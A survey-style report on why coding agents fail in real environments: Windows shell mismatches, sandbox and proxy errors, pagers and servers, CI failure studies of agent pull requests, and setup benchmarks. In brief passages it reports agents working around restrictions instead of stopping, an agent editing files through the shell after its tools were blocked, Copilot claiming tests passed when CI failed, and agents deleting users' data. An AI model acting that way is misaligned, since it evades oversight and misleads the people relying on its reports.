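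Two Copilot reports concern the harness's handling of the terminal more than the model's choice of command. On Linux, Ctrl+U clears the line a user is typing. *Copilot sends literal ^U character to Terminal instead of executing "Clear Line" command* reports that when Copilot sent this keystroke to PowerShell, PowerShell inserted it into the command as a stray character, which caused a syntax error. In *Github Copilot's problem with Powershell Here-strings*, the model uses valid PowerShell syntax for multi-line text, but the line breaks are lost on the way to the terminal. PowerShell then waits indefinitely for the text to end and shows no error.

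The shell can also change during a session. *Agent terminal confusion* describes an agent that opened another shell or an R prompt (R is a statistics language) and lost track of which one it was typing into. Checking the shell once at the start of the session would not prevent that.

### How often, and why

These posts establish that the failures happen, and they often show the mechanism and the software version involved. But they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because people whose commands work have little reason to post and nobody counts the sessions without failures. Experiences also differ widely. Denicola (2026), in *My Agentic Coding Setup, July 2026*, calls agentic coding on Windows "essentially impossible", citing trouble with quoting and UTF-8 text encoding. In *How are you using the Codex app on Windows?*, a Windows user of Codex and Claude Code who avoids WSL writes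 that the models often get Windows commands right. That user's failures came mostly from tools missing from the search path, and listing the tools' full paths in a file often fixed them.

Session logs give a better estimate than user reports of how common these errors are, though not for Windows alone. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 real sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. Operational errors, which include operating-system mismatches, wrong paths and malformed commands, appeared in 2.87% of these episodes. The share was 4.32% in command-line tools and 2.09% in editors. Shell mismatches are only part of this category, so they account for a small fraction of the episodes.

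That figure almost certainly undercounts the errors. When an agent reads the error message and quickly fixes the command, the developer has nothing to object to, and the logs come only from developers who agreed to share them. When the log showed how an operational error ended, the agent had corrected it unprompted about 20% of the time, compared with 3% for all resolved episodes. Tang and colleagues describe the 20% as a share of all operational errors, but their totals include only about 45 self-corrections of any kind, too few for that to be correct.

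Operational errors were also the most likely to recur. When consecutive sessions in a repository both contained a visible problem, the second was about four times as likely as usual to have an operational error if the first had one. This could be because the machine stays the same between sessions, or because the user keeps giving the agent the same kind of task.

Other evidence suggests that the problem recurs but doesn't establish its size. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), a study of bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, lists shell incompatibility as a separate category. *RepoLaunch* (2026) found that agents failed to run code more often on Windows tasks. The consequences are occasionally serious. Jin and colleagues mention incidents on Windows in which agents deleted users' data or exposed their credentials.

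In late 2025, OpenAI confirmed part of the training explanation when it described WSL as an alternative to PowerShell, with tools that "match the majority of tasks that our models see in training". Native Windows was therefore less familiar to those models. But none of these reports contains a detail as specific to training containers as `/testbed`, so pretraining could also explain the errors.

A poor description of the machine can explain an agent's first wrong command, as it did in the Cmd case. It explains less well why an agent repeats the mistake after being corrected, because the conversation then contains both the error and the correction, unless the harness has shortened the history. Denicola attributes the problem to heavy training on bash. That fits the repeated mistakes, but users of a finished product can't test it by comparing the model before and after that training.

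### PowerShell, Git Bash or WSL

Products have responded by having the agent work in PowerShell, giving it bash on Windows, or moving it into Linux.

OpenAI now favors PowerShell. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Codex coding app to Windows* (2026) reported that the Codex desktop app reached Windows on March 4, 2026. The agent runs commands in PowerShell by default, according to OpenAI's *Windows* documentation. OpenAI currently recommends using native Windows first, and WSL when a project needs Linux or the native sandbox doesn't work. In late 2025 the native sandbox was still experimental. OpenAI has since changed its models and its harness, so the firmer advice doesn't show how much training on Windows contributed.

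An agent running natively uses the same Python, compilers and paths as the developer, and can test a Windows program on Windows. The model still has to write correct PowerShell for the installed version. A security setting can also block a correct command. For example, `npm`, which installs JavaScript packages, can fail in PowerShell with the message "running scripts is disabled on this system" until the user changes the setting.

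Users may not be allowed to change such settings on a company computer. *Agent mode fails on Windows with PowerShell Constrained Language Mode* describes machines whose security policy blocked the temporary scripts that Cursor wrapped its commands in. This made the agent unusable, no matter how good the model's PowerShell was.

Claude Code's first version for native Windows required Git Bash, which was itself an assumption about the machine. *Claude CodeがWindowsでも使えるようになったので試した* describes a Japanese user whose copy of bash was in a folder where another package manager had put it. Claude Code reported that it required Git Bash until the user supplied the exact path. In early April 2026, Anthropic still offered direct PowerShell commands only as an optional preview. According to Anthropic's *Week 18 · April 27* (2026) release notes, Claude Code no longer requires Git Bash. It uses PowerShell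 when bash is absent, and treats PowerShell as the primary shell when the user has enabled the PowerShell tool. Anthropic still recommends Git for Windows so that the bash tool works.

Git Bash removes most of the syntax problem because `&&`, bash quoting and the GNU form of `sed -i` work, but the programs that bash starts are still Windows programs. Nous Research's *Windows (Native) Guide* lists the problems that remained in its Hermes agent, which also sends commands through Git Bash. Python crashed on characters outside the old Windows encodings. Some tools failed because Windows needs the `.cmd` version of a command, such as `npx.cmd` instead of `npx`. The edit command silently did nothing because a library looked for text editors in `/usr/bin` and found none.

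The worst of these bugs was in Hermes's own code. On Linux and macOS, the Python call `os.kill(pid, 0)` only checks whether a process is running. On Windows, the 0 means Ctrl+C, so checking on a process could kill it without any message. Nous Research replaced 14 such calls across 11 files and added an automatic check that blocks new ones. Using a different shell would not have prevented this bug, and an agent that writes Python for Windows can introduce it into a user's project.

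WSL is the most complete workaround because it gives the agent a real Linux shell, GNU tools, Linux paths and, in the Linux part of the disk, case-sensitive filenames. But the harness has to start inside WSL. In *Cursor Agent consitently fails to run unix commands*, the agent ran Unix commands on Windows and never switched to the installed WSL by itself. It hung when the user asked it to switch, though a written rule to enter WSL first later seemed to help.

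The boundary between Windows and WSL also causes problems. WSL shows the Windows drive as `/mnt/c`, and OpenAI warns that projects stored there can be slower and have more trouble with permissions and symbolic links (files that point to other files). SoluTerminal's *Running Claude Code and Codex on Windows* (2026), a tool vendor's guide updated in mid-November, is by someone who uses both agents daily, mostly inside WSL. It attributes more of the trouble to "the plumbing" than to the models. With one common setting, WSL empties the `/tmp` folder at every start, deleting any uncommitted work an agent has left there. An agent in WSL can also read everything on the C: drive that the user can, unless the user disables WSL's access to the drive.

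WSL also runs the tests on Linux. If a program's customers use Windows, the tests can all pass in WSL without checking how the program handles drive letters, Windows line endings and file locks.

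## Documentation and user reports on sandboxes, networks and terminals

A correct command can still fail if the product running the agent forbids it, if the network blocks it, or if it waits for someone to type an answer. Agents rarely meet these obstacles in training. In a typical training container, the agent runs as root, so it can write to every file, and no one has to approve its commands.

### What three products allow by default

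Besides a sandbox, products use approval rules, which determine whether a command may run at all and who has to agree.

| Setting | File writes | Network access for commands | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical training container | Everywhere | Often none, with packages already installed | None |
| Codex on a user's computer | Project folder and temporary folders, except `.git` | None | The user, when the agent asks to go further |
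| Claude Code, sandbox off (the default) | Wherever the user can write | Whatever the user can reach | A second model, in most interactive sessions |
| Claude Code, sandbox on | Project folder and a temporary folder, except protected files | Approved hosts only, from a list that starts empty | Depends on the mode |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | A separate Linux machine run by GitHub | GitHub, common package servers and a few other hosts | None while it works; the result is a pull request |

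The Codex row comes from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Because `.git` is read-only, an ordinary `git commit` needs the user's approval. Codex cloud, which runs in OpenAI's containers, has network access while it installs dependencies, then goes offline and removes passwords and other secrets before the agent starts. The agent may therefore be unable to log in to a private package server that the setup script could use.

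In Claude Code, approvals matter more than the sandbox, which is off by default and doesn't run on native Windows. Interactive sessions now normally start in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews most shell commands in place of the user. One reason Anthropic gives for the change is that users approved 97% of permission prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In a test with 1,053 paid participants, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%.

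The classifier lets an agent install dependencies that the project declares, but blocks it from using a public package server in place of a company's internal one. Scripted runs have no user to ask, and by default they deny any call that needs approval.

The Copilot cloud agent, earlier called the coding agent, works in the background on GitHub's CI service. Its firewall is on by default and allows connections to the package servers of most popular languages. The firewall does not cover setup steps that run before the agent. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that organizations can set one policy for all their repositories, though by default each repository has its own setting. The firewall does not work on Windows, so projects that need Windows must run without it.

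A training container without network access already holds the packages the task needs. On a laptop, the agent may have to install them first, and Codex's default sandbox blocks the installation.

### Blocked downloads and proxies

*Clarify escalation guidance for sandbox-related network failures* (daniel-oai, 2026), a February 2026 change to Codex's instructions, describes asking Codex to create a small Rust program and install one dependency, `anyhow`. The sandbox had no network access, so the installation failed with "Could not resolve host: index.crates.io". The same message appears when a DNS server, which translates host names into addresses, is broken. Codex could mistake the error for a temporary fault and give up without asking for network access.

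The new instructions list name-lookup, registry and download failures as likely effects of the sandbox. They tell the model to rerun the command with a request for approval. daniel-oai expected the change to make the model more likely to request approval but gave no success rates.

Rerunning a command outside the sandbox is also the clearest test of whether the sandbox caused the failure. In *Sandboxed DNS resolution intermittently fails for external Postgres endpoints*, a Codex user's database command sometimes failed with "no such host" and worked immediately when repeated with wider permissions. That rules out a misspelled host name and a fault in the program. The rerun doesn't explain why the failure was intermittent, but the user suspected a bug in the sandbox.

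Proxies, which are programs that forward network traffic and can refuse some of it, produce a wider range of errors. Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy, and many companies run their own. Programs such as `curl`, `npm` and git over HTTPS find the proxy through environment variables, but most database drivers and plain `ssh` ignore those variables. Anthropic warns that programs that ignore them cannot connect even to an approved host.

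| What the command reports | Tempting explanation | Possible cause | Observation that would tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could not resolve host" | A temporary DNS fault | Commands have no network, or the program ignores the proxy | The same command works outside the sandbox |
| A 403 response | The server rejected the login | The proxy refused the host | An approved host responds normally |
| "Network is unreachable" | The server is down | The program ignores the proxy | `curl` reaches the same host |
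| A connection timeout | The server is slow | A firewall is blocking the host | An approved host answers at once |

In *Codex internet access not working*, a Codex cloud user reported that requests failed with ENETUNREACH ("network unreachable") once the agent took over, even though internet access was on and `npm ci` had installed the packages during setup. The user suspected a fault in the list of allowed sites. Earlier in the thread, someone had replied to another report of the same error that web requests from Node had to use the proxy variable. If that was also the cause here, `curl` would have worked in the same session, which would have narrowed the problem to Node.

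`ping` is a poor test of network access. It uses a different protocol from web requests, and Claude Code's sandbox always blocks it, so an agent that runs `ping` first may wrongly conclude that it is offline.

Timeouts are harder to interpret because they don't mention a rule. The instructions for GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, a separate tool for automated workflows, include a test request to a forbidden site that should time out while connecting. An agent might retry or raise the time limit, but neither can help. The firewall's record is better evidence than the timeout. For agents in Docker's sandboxes, *Troubleshooting* recommends `sbx policy log`, which lists blocked requests.

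### Documentation that the agent never looks up

An agent trained without internet access may have the opposite habit and never look anything up. It then writes a function call from memory, and if the library has changed, the error points to the code without indicating that the agent could have searched for the current documentation.

Codex's defaults make this mistake easy. Commands have no network access, but the agent has a separate web search tool, which is on by default and returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains. A failed `curl` therefore doesn't show whether the agent can find documentation. Claude Code's search and page-fetching tools also run outside its sandbox and follow their own permission rules. An agent could check whether search works by calling the search tool once.

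Issue reports are a poor guide to how common this is, because users see an outdated function call and have little reason to report that the agent never searched.

### Blocked writes that look like bugs

When a sandbox blocks a write, the error usually comes from the program that tried to write. In *Sandbox in Dev Container*, a developer ran Maven, a Java build tool, under Cursor's sandbox, and writes inside the project folder failed with "Permission denied". The test project had no application code that could have caused the error. In a real project, an agent seeing the same message might change the build file or the output path.

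A simple check is to run `echo x > probe.txt` in the same folder. The command uses neither Maven nor the project's code, so if it also fails, the problem lies elsewhere. Ordinary file permissions could still be the cause, but if `ls -l` shows that the user has write permission for the folder, a sandbox is more likely.

People misread these errors too. *Agent editing files with shell/python* concerns a git worktree, a second working copy of a repository in which `.git` is a small file instead of a folder. The agent's reading and editing tools returned "Permission denied", and, as the title indicates, the agent began editing files through the shell and Python instead. An early suggestion in the thread was to mark the project as trusted. Cursor's representative later identified a known bug in which the Linux sandbox blocked the `.git` file and the tools lost access to the whole project.

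Claude Code's sandbox protects certain files inside the project so that a command can't change the agent's own permissions. If `git checkout` has to replace one of them, it fails with "unable to unlink old", and on Linux the message ends in "Read-only file system". The agent can still write to neighboring files, even though the error looks like one from a damaged or wrongly mounted disk.

On Linux, one of these sandbox protections deletes a folder named `objects` or `refs` if it appears at the top of the project while a command is running, because such folders could turn the project into a bare git repository. A program that stores its results in `objects` could finish without an error and still lose them. Renaming the output folder would show whether the name was the problem.

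When a sandbox blocks access to a remote repository, the error can look like a failed login. Apache Magpie's troubleshooting guide describes a sandbox that keeps `git push` from reaching the program that holds the user's SSH keys. The operating system returns "Operation not permitted", but the user sees "Permission denied" or a message that the key program is unreachable. Creating a new key would not help. In Zhao and colleagues' study, one agent made the reverse mistake and took a missing `sudo` program for a lack of permission, so the word "permission" in an error is weak evidence of the cause.

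Codex allows a more direct check with its `codex sandbox` command, which runs any program under the sandbox's rules. On a Mac, the `--log-denials` option records what the sandbox blocked.

### Passwords, pagers and servers

An agent running as root in a container can install system software without a password, but on a laptop `sudo` normally asks for one. In *Regression*, a Cursor user's report from October 2025, the agent received the message "sudo: a terminal is required to read the password". In an older version of Cursor, the terminal had paused so the user could type the password.

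The rest of the message describes another way to pass the password to `sudo`, which doesn't help an agent that doesn't have it. An agent might also conclude that the package is unavailable or that the installation script is broken. Running `sudo -n true` distinguishes these cases because it only tests whether `sudo` works without a password. If it fails because `sudo` needs a password, the agent should ask the user to run the original command.

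Other commands wait for a keypress. Git shows long output in a pager, a program that displays one screen at a time and closes when the user presses Q, but only when the output goes to a terminal. Many harnesses capture output through a pipe instead, so an agent can run `git log` thousands of times in training without opening a pager.

GitLab's coding agent, Duo, runs commands in a real terminal. In GitLab's *When Duo runs a command that the output is displayed*, `git log` left Duo stuck until the user found the terminal and pressed Q. The agent gets no message, and if the harness eventually stops the command, git or the repository may look broken. In *Cursor 2.0 gets stuck every time I ask it*, a Cursor user with the same problem asked for agents to distinguish their own timeouts from other errors. If the pager was the cause, `git --no-pager log` returns immediately.

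Turning pagers off can cause other faults. *Commands Broken in Integrated Terminal Due to PAGER Setting* reports that git's help command printed "command not found" instead of the help text, and blames Cursor's replacement for the pager. In *Terminal tool fails to process command output*, GitHub's command-line tool appeared to fail with "No such file or directory" errors that named `head` and `cat`. An agent could easily start looking for a missing project file, but the user avoided the error by changing only the GitHub tool's pager setting. Cline, another coding agent, recommends settings that turn pagers off only in terminals the agent uses.

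An agent can also wait forever on a development server, because a command such as `npm run dev`, which starts a local copy of a website, keeps running until someone stops it. *Chat Execution Issues with Long-Running Terminal Commands*, from July 2025, describes this problem in Cursor. It also reports that when the server crashed at startup and the command ended, the agent took that for success, and later steps failed because the server wasn't running.

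Finishing without a visible error is good evidence that most commands succeeded, but a server that finishes early has usually failed. The report proposes starting servers in the background and then checking that they respond.

Even that check can give a false result inside a sandbox. Under Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, each command has its own private `localhost`, the address a computer uses to reach itself. A separate `curl localhost:3000` therefore can't reach a running server, and a working database can look as if it never started. The check has to run in the same command as the server, or both have to run outside the sandbox.

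Jest, a JavaScript test runner, can hang in Claude Code's sandbox because it relies on Watchman, a file-watching program that does not work there. The hang looks like an endless loop in the project's tests. Anthropic recommends running `jest --no-watchman`. If the tests then finish, the project's code did not cause the hang.

Output can also arrive incomplete or altered. In *Copilot does not detect terminal command has completed*, users describe Copilot missing a command's output and trying to fix problems that did not exist. One participant works around this by adding `; echo ""` to every command so that the output ends in a new line. In bash, the exit status, the number that indicates success or failure, then comes from `echo`, so `npm test; echo ""` reports success even when tests fail.

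Many programs insert invisible color codes when they write to a terminal, and a search for "error: missing file" can fail if a code falls between the words. `cat -v` makes the codes visible. A search can also miss text that the harness removed to shorten a long result. Saving the output to a file and counting its lines with `wc -l` would reveal the cut.

### Labelling a refusal or leaving the model to infer it

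A message such as "the sandbox blocked pypi.org" would resolve many of these cases in one step. Claude Code adds the name of a blocked host to the command's result. Users in *Randomly blocked Internet Access in Codex despite unrestricted-Access Setting* quote a Codex cloud notice that "some requests were blocked due to network access restrictions". Copilot's warning includes the address and the command, but GitHub places it in the pull request, where it mainly helps the reviewer.

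Kraishan found that models notice explicit tool errors more often than plausible wrong values, which offers some indirect support for labels. However, a blocked download already produces an error, and the experiment did not test whether agents identify an error's cause.

Labels are not always possible, and they can be wrong. An operating system returns only a short error code, which each program may reword. *clash 0.5.1*, an add-on that applies security rules to coding agents, searches command output for phrases such as "operation not permitted", works out which paths its rules blocked, and reports them to the agent. It has to check the paths because a real permissions bug can produce the same phrase. The Codex network notice, for example, appeared for some users who had already allowed unrestricted access. A harness often cannot determine why a company's proxy refused a connection, so the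 model still has to infer the reason.

Inferring the cause of a failure can also lead to unnecessary requests for access. A model following Codex's new instructions might attribute a failure to the sandbox when the real cause is a misspelled host name, and then request wider access. If Codex users approve requests as readily as Claude Code users do, most will approve this one, and the command will run with less protection and still fail.

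A more serious objection to labels is that an agent that knows what blocked it may look for another route. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Hiding the cause would not prevent this, since agents also try alternatives when they mistake a refusal for a bug. A label therefore needs an instruction about what to do next. Codex instructs the model to request approval and not to use other tools to bypass the approval system. Claude Code's administrators can go further and disable retries outside the sandbox.

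On this evidence, the harness should label every limit it enforces, and models should learn to infer the rest. Researchers could test how much each part helps by running the Rust task from the Codex change with the bare error, with the new instructions and with an explicit label, and counting how often the agent asks for access. They would also need runs with a real DNS failure, to count how often the agent asks for access that can't help.

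## Observational studies of agent-written changes in continuous integration

An agent can also hardcode an environment convention into the code it writes. The code then works on the agent's machine but fails on another, often in CI. Researchers have examined CI results for tens of thousands of agents' pull requests. The results show how often the pull requests fail, but not how often an assumption about the machine is the cause.

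### One change on nine machines

Many projects test each change with a build matrix, a list of operating systems and language versions that the CI service combines. The service runs one job for each combination unless the project excludes some (GitHub, *About matrix strategies*). For example, three operating systems and three Python versions give nine jobs.

In this invented example, an agent working on Ubuntu with Python 3.12 adds a module that reads settings files. The module imports `tomllib`, Python's built-in reader for TOML files. One of its tests uses `os.path.isabs` to check that `/srv/app` is an absolute path. Every test passes in the agent's environment, but four of the nine CI jobs fail.

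| | Python 3.10 | Python 3.12 | Python 3.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | Fails: no `tomllib` | Passes (the agent's environment) | Passes |
| macOS | Fails: no `tomllib` | Passes | Passes |
| Windows | Fails: no `tomllib` | Passes | Fails: `/srv/app` is not absolute |

Python gained `tomllib` in version 3.11, so the whole 3.10 column fails. The other failure occurs only on Windows with Python 3.13, which stopped treating a Windows path with a single leading slash and no drive letter as absolute. An agent that had also tested on Windows with Python 3.12 would still have missed it.

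A failing column suggests a problem with the language version, and a failing row suggests a problem with the operating system. If all nine jobs fail, the change is probably wrong everywhere, or something the jobs share, such as a package server, is down. However, GitHub by default cancels the remaining jobs in a matrix as soon as one fails, so if the Ubuntu job with Python 3.10 fails first, the Windows problem may stay hidden until the agent has fixed the import and CI runs again.

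Pull request 14906 in opencode, an open-source coding agent, rewrote tests that failed on Windows because they relied on `/tmp` and `/etc/passwd`, which a standard Windows installation lacks. The case shows how hardcoded conventions can break code on another platform, but people hardcode such paths too, so it isn't evidence of how often agents cause the problem.

These failures were visible, but a hardcoded path can also hide a failure. For example, a test might check that a sandbox blocks attempts to read `/etc/passwd`. Windows has no such file, so the read would fail and the test would pass even if the sandbox were broken. A portable test would create its own file outside the permitted folder and try to read that.

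### How often agents' changes fail

Most of the research uses one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests by OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. A curated subset contains 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 GitHub stars. These date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the results describe agents that are now well over a year old.

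*Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) and *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) count workflow runs. In each run, GitHub executes a project's CI instructions once, so the nine jobs above count as a single failed run if they belong to one workflow. For *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) gathered their own sample from the same period and looked instead at the checks on pull requests that developers had already merged.

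Other researchers read rejected pull requests and recorded the main reason for each rejection. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) covers all kinds of changes. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) and *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026) cover only bug fixes.

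| Study | Sample | What counts as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | 61,837 workflow runs | The run failed (cancelled runs excluded) | About 19% |
| Ghaleb | 99,930 workflow runs | The run failed or was cancelled | About 25% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | 6,337 merged pull requests | Checks were failing at the merge | 16.5% for core developers, 20.0% for others |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 562 rejected pull requests | CI or test failure was the main reason | 17.6% |
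| Alam and colleagues | 326 rejected fixes | Test, build or deployment failure was the main reason | 23.3% |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 rejected fixes, none by Codex | CI failure was the main reason | 6.9% |

The last three rows are not CI failure rates. A rejected pull request may have failing checks even though the maintainer closed it for another reason, such as a duplicate fix. Abujadallah and colleagues found no clear reason for the rejection in 49.3% of their sample.

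Codex explains most of the gap between the two studies of bug fixes. Of the 59 rejections that Alam and colleagues attribute to failing tests, 50 were Codex's. Without Codex, the combined share for tests, builds and deployment falls from 23.3% to about 7%, close to the other study's 6.9%. The 7% is approximate because the breakdown by agent doesn't add up exactly. Codex did not necessarily write worse code. Maintainers merged about 82% of its fixes, so a few repositories with strict checks could account for many of its rejections.

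Codex has the highest success rate for workflow runs in Shah and colleagues' data, at 94%, but the lowest in Ghaleb's, at 64%. The 94% figure comes from only 180 runs, although Codex opened 21,799 of the curated pull requests. Shah and colleagues kept only runs triggered by an agent, and Codex opens pull requests through the account of the developer who launched it, so this filter probably removed most of its runs. A ranking of agents based on either study would be unreliable.

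Failing checks appear to matter to maintainers. Ehsani and colleagues looked up the checks on the last commit of every curated pull request and found that each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. But none of these studies reports how often people's changes failed CI in the same repositories over the same period, so the rates can't show whether agents fail more often than people do.

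### Environment causes and faulty code

None of these studies separates failures caused by a missing tool, wrong version, bad path or blocked connection from those caused by faulty code. Abujadallah and colleagues put failing tests and infrastructure problems in one category. Ehsani and colleagues define their category as failures caused by the pull request's own changes, but one of their examples is a merge conflict, which arises when someone else has edited the same lines. Shah and colleagues sort failed pull requests by purpose, such as bug fix or documentation.

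In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejections and classed 35.7% as clear failures by the agent, using failing checks as one of the signs. Under that rule, a pull request that a maintainer closed because of a broken CI server could be counted as the agent's failure.

"Environment cause" is also ambiguous. It can refer to a package server outage, which no change to the code would fix. It can also refer to the `tomllib` failure, where the code is faulty because it assumes something unchecked about the machine and can't run on Python 3.10, which the project tests on and presumably supports. A useful classification would have at least three categories: CI failures unrelated to the change, code that works only on some of the supported machines, and code that is wrong on all of them.

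Researchers could make most of these distinctions with five pieces of information about each failed job:

- **The operating system and language version**, with the results of the other jobs in the matrix.
- **The result of the same job just before the change.** If it was already failing, the change is probably not responsible.
- **A second run of the same code.** If it passes, the cause may be an unreliable test or a temporary network fault.
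- **The log**, which may name the missing module, command or host.
- **The agent's session**, which shows what machine it used and whether the tests passed there.

Cynthia and colleagues describe a case in which a developer told Copilot that CI was failing. Copilot replied that it had resolved the issue and that all tests now passed, but CI failed again. Copilot may have run the tests successfully on a different machine, run only some of them, or not run them at all. The pull request alone doesn't show which of these happened, but the session record would help determine it.

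GitHub deletes CI logs after 90 days by default, so most logs for the AIDev pull requests are probably gone. Researchers could instead rerun the code from before and after each change on several systems. *An Empirical Analysis of Cross-OS Portability Issues in Python Projects* (Silva, Farahat and d'Amorim, 2026) took a similar approach to Python projects in general, running the tests of 500 projects on Ubuntu, macOS and Windows. Results differed between systems for 2.16% of all tests, and 56 projects (11.2%) had at least one such test.

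Those figures describe whole projects, regardless of who wrote the code, so they can't be applied to agents' changes, but the causes are still informative. After adding problems reported by users, Silva and colleagues counted 151 affected projects. In 62 of them, the problem involved files and directories, including path separators, line endings and text encodings. Processes and shells were the next most common cause, with 25 projects.

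Many of these problems could be identified from logs alone. Silva and colleagues divided the causes into 24 types and found that 15 produce a distinctive error message. For example, "No module named 'fcntl'" points to a module that exists only on Unix systems. Identifying the other nine requires reading the code. Language models could do some of the sorting, but those the study tested identified portability problems with only 40–79% accuracy.

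*CI-Repair-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing CI failures, has a model judge whether a changed file is responsible for the failed jobs, based on the file's edits and a description of those jobs. These judgments could help separate failures that the change caused from those it didn't, but they wouldn't show whether a faulty change came from a false assumption about the machine.

### Failures that never reach the data

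Many mistakes never show up in CI because the agent runs the tests, sees an error and fixes it before anyone opens a pull request. *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a project written entirely by Claude Code, searched session transcripts for these repairs, in which a test fails, the agent edits something, and the test then passes. An AI model sorted the episodes into faults in the program, faults in the tests, tests that the agent had forgotten to update, and deliberate breakages to check that a test worked. It would be simple to add a category for wrong assumptions about the machine.

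This selection affects the mix of failures as well as their number. An agent can find ordinary bugs by running the tests on its own machine, but that won't reveal a fault that appears only on Windows. Environment problems could therefore make up a larger share of CI failures than of the agent's mistakes overall. An agent that can't run the tests would send both kinds of mistake to CI.

People also repair agents' changes after the pull request is open. In one of Cynthia and colleagues' examples, Copilot reorganized a project in eight commits and failed the checks. A core developer then added 19 commits to fix type errors, imports and other problems. In 15.4% of the merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues sampled, reviewers either added their own commits or gave feedback that led to revisions, often because of missing tests or CI configuration. Ehsani and colleagues checked only the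 last commit, so their method counts such a repair as a success. Counting every workflow run includes the earlier failures but gives more weight to pull requests that took many attempts.

The choice of repositories matters at least as much. After *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) filtered AIDev, one repository, mochilang/mochi, supplied 39.3% of the remaining 19,403 pull requests, so a pooled failure rate can depend heavily on a single project's CI setup. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) found that differences between repositories account for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stay open, after adjusting for the agent and the size of the change. Repositories also differed more in how they handled agents' pull requests than in how they handled people's.

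Russo did not model CI results, but they probably depend on the repository too, because each project chooses its own checks. A change that breaks only on Windows will pass in a project that tests only on Ubuntu. Some projects run no checks. In Cynthia and colleagues' sample, 11.2% of the pull requests merged by core developers and 19.1% of those merged by others had none. A project with a large test matrix has more chances to record a failure. This could help explain why Shah and colleagues found somewhat lower success rates in repositories with more agent pull requests. They suggest that agents may make CI less reliable.

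Russo reports that 57.7% of the merged pull requests in the curated subset were merged within six minutes of opening. A slow test suite running on three operating systems may not have finished by then.

These datasets also include only pull requests that researchers can recognize as an agent's, usually from an account name, branch name or credit line. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) studied changes to the files that configure servers and cloud services. It attributed 27,842 pull requests to agents whose involvement was not disclosed, compared with 10,779 where it was disclosed. Maintainers merged 87.4% of the undisclosed group and 76.3% of the disclosed one. If the same holds for other kinds of code, CI studies based on visible labels miss much of what agents write, and the pull requests they miss may fail at a different rate.

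## Benchmarks of repository setup and dependency installation

A CI server follows setup instructions that the project's developers maintain, but an agent with a fresh copy of an unfamiliar project often has to work out those steps itself, as on Mara's laptop. Since 2025, several benchmarks have measured setup separately from bug fixing. Their headline scores range from 7% to 92%, but they use different projects and models and define a working environment differently.

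### From a fresh copy to a test result

Setup starts with finding the instructions, which may be in a README, a contributor guide, a web page or the project's CI files. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev, 2025) introduces SetupAgent, which reads these sources, extracts the installation and test commands and runs them in a clean container. When a command fails, a language model reads the error and revises the commands, for up to four rounds.

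SetupAgent set up 44 of 154 Python applications. It set up 33 when it could read only the CI files, and 15 when it could read only text files such as READMEs. CI files are probably the better guide because a server runs them on every change, so an outdated command soon causes a visible failure. SetupAgent set up only 11 applications without the rounds of revision.

The agent then has to choose a language version. SetupAgent first checks `pyproject.toml` and `setup.py`, where Python projects can state which versions they support. If it finds nothing there, a language model looks for hints in other files, and the date of the task narrows the choice.

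*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin et al., 2025) found that wrong Python and Java versions were a common reason setup scripts failed. For example, tablib, a library for tabular data, requires Python 3.9 or later. One agent chose Python 3.8 and then tried to install the packages with Ubuntu's system installer, which failed. Another agent read `pyproject.toml` first, chose a suitable version and installed everything.

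A stated minimum Python version can mislead an agent working on old code. A 2019 project that requires "Python 3.6 or later" formally allows Python 3.12, but that release removed `imp`, a module that some older projects import.

The agent must then install packages. Some are for the language, such as those that pip installs, and others are for the operating system, such as compilers and graphics libraries. A package's name may differ from the name used in the code. For example, code that contains `import docx` may need the package `python-docx`. *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (Pan, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent installed the wrong `docx` package instead. Requirements also tend to appear one at a time. A Python package may need a compiler, the compiler may need a system library, and the tests may then need a database.

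Projects in compiled languages also need a build before any test can run. Most Python projects work with pytest, but a C++ project may use GoogleTest, Catch2 or CTest, each with its own options and output format.

Finally, the agent has to decide whether the environment is correct. Even in a correct environment, a few tests may fail because of bugs in the project, especially in a copy from just before a bug fix. SetupAgent therefore accepts an environment if at least 95% of the tests pass. A lower threshold would accept environments that lack a package only some tests use.

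### Why old commits need old packages

The code in a SWE-bench task may be years old, but an installer normally fetches the newest package versions that the project's requirements allow.

A project from April 2022 might use `np.float`, a name from the numerical library NumPy, and list `numpy` in its requirements without a version. The code would have run then, but NumPy removed that name in version 1.24, released in December 2022. A fresh installation today gets a later version of NumPy, so the unchanged code stops with an error.

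A newer version of a package can also change a result silently. Adding a Python float to a single-precision NumPy number produces a double-precision result in NumPy 1 but a single-precision result in NumPy 2. A test that compares many decimal places could then fail, and an agent might look for the bug in the project's code.

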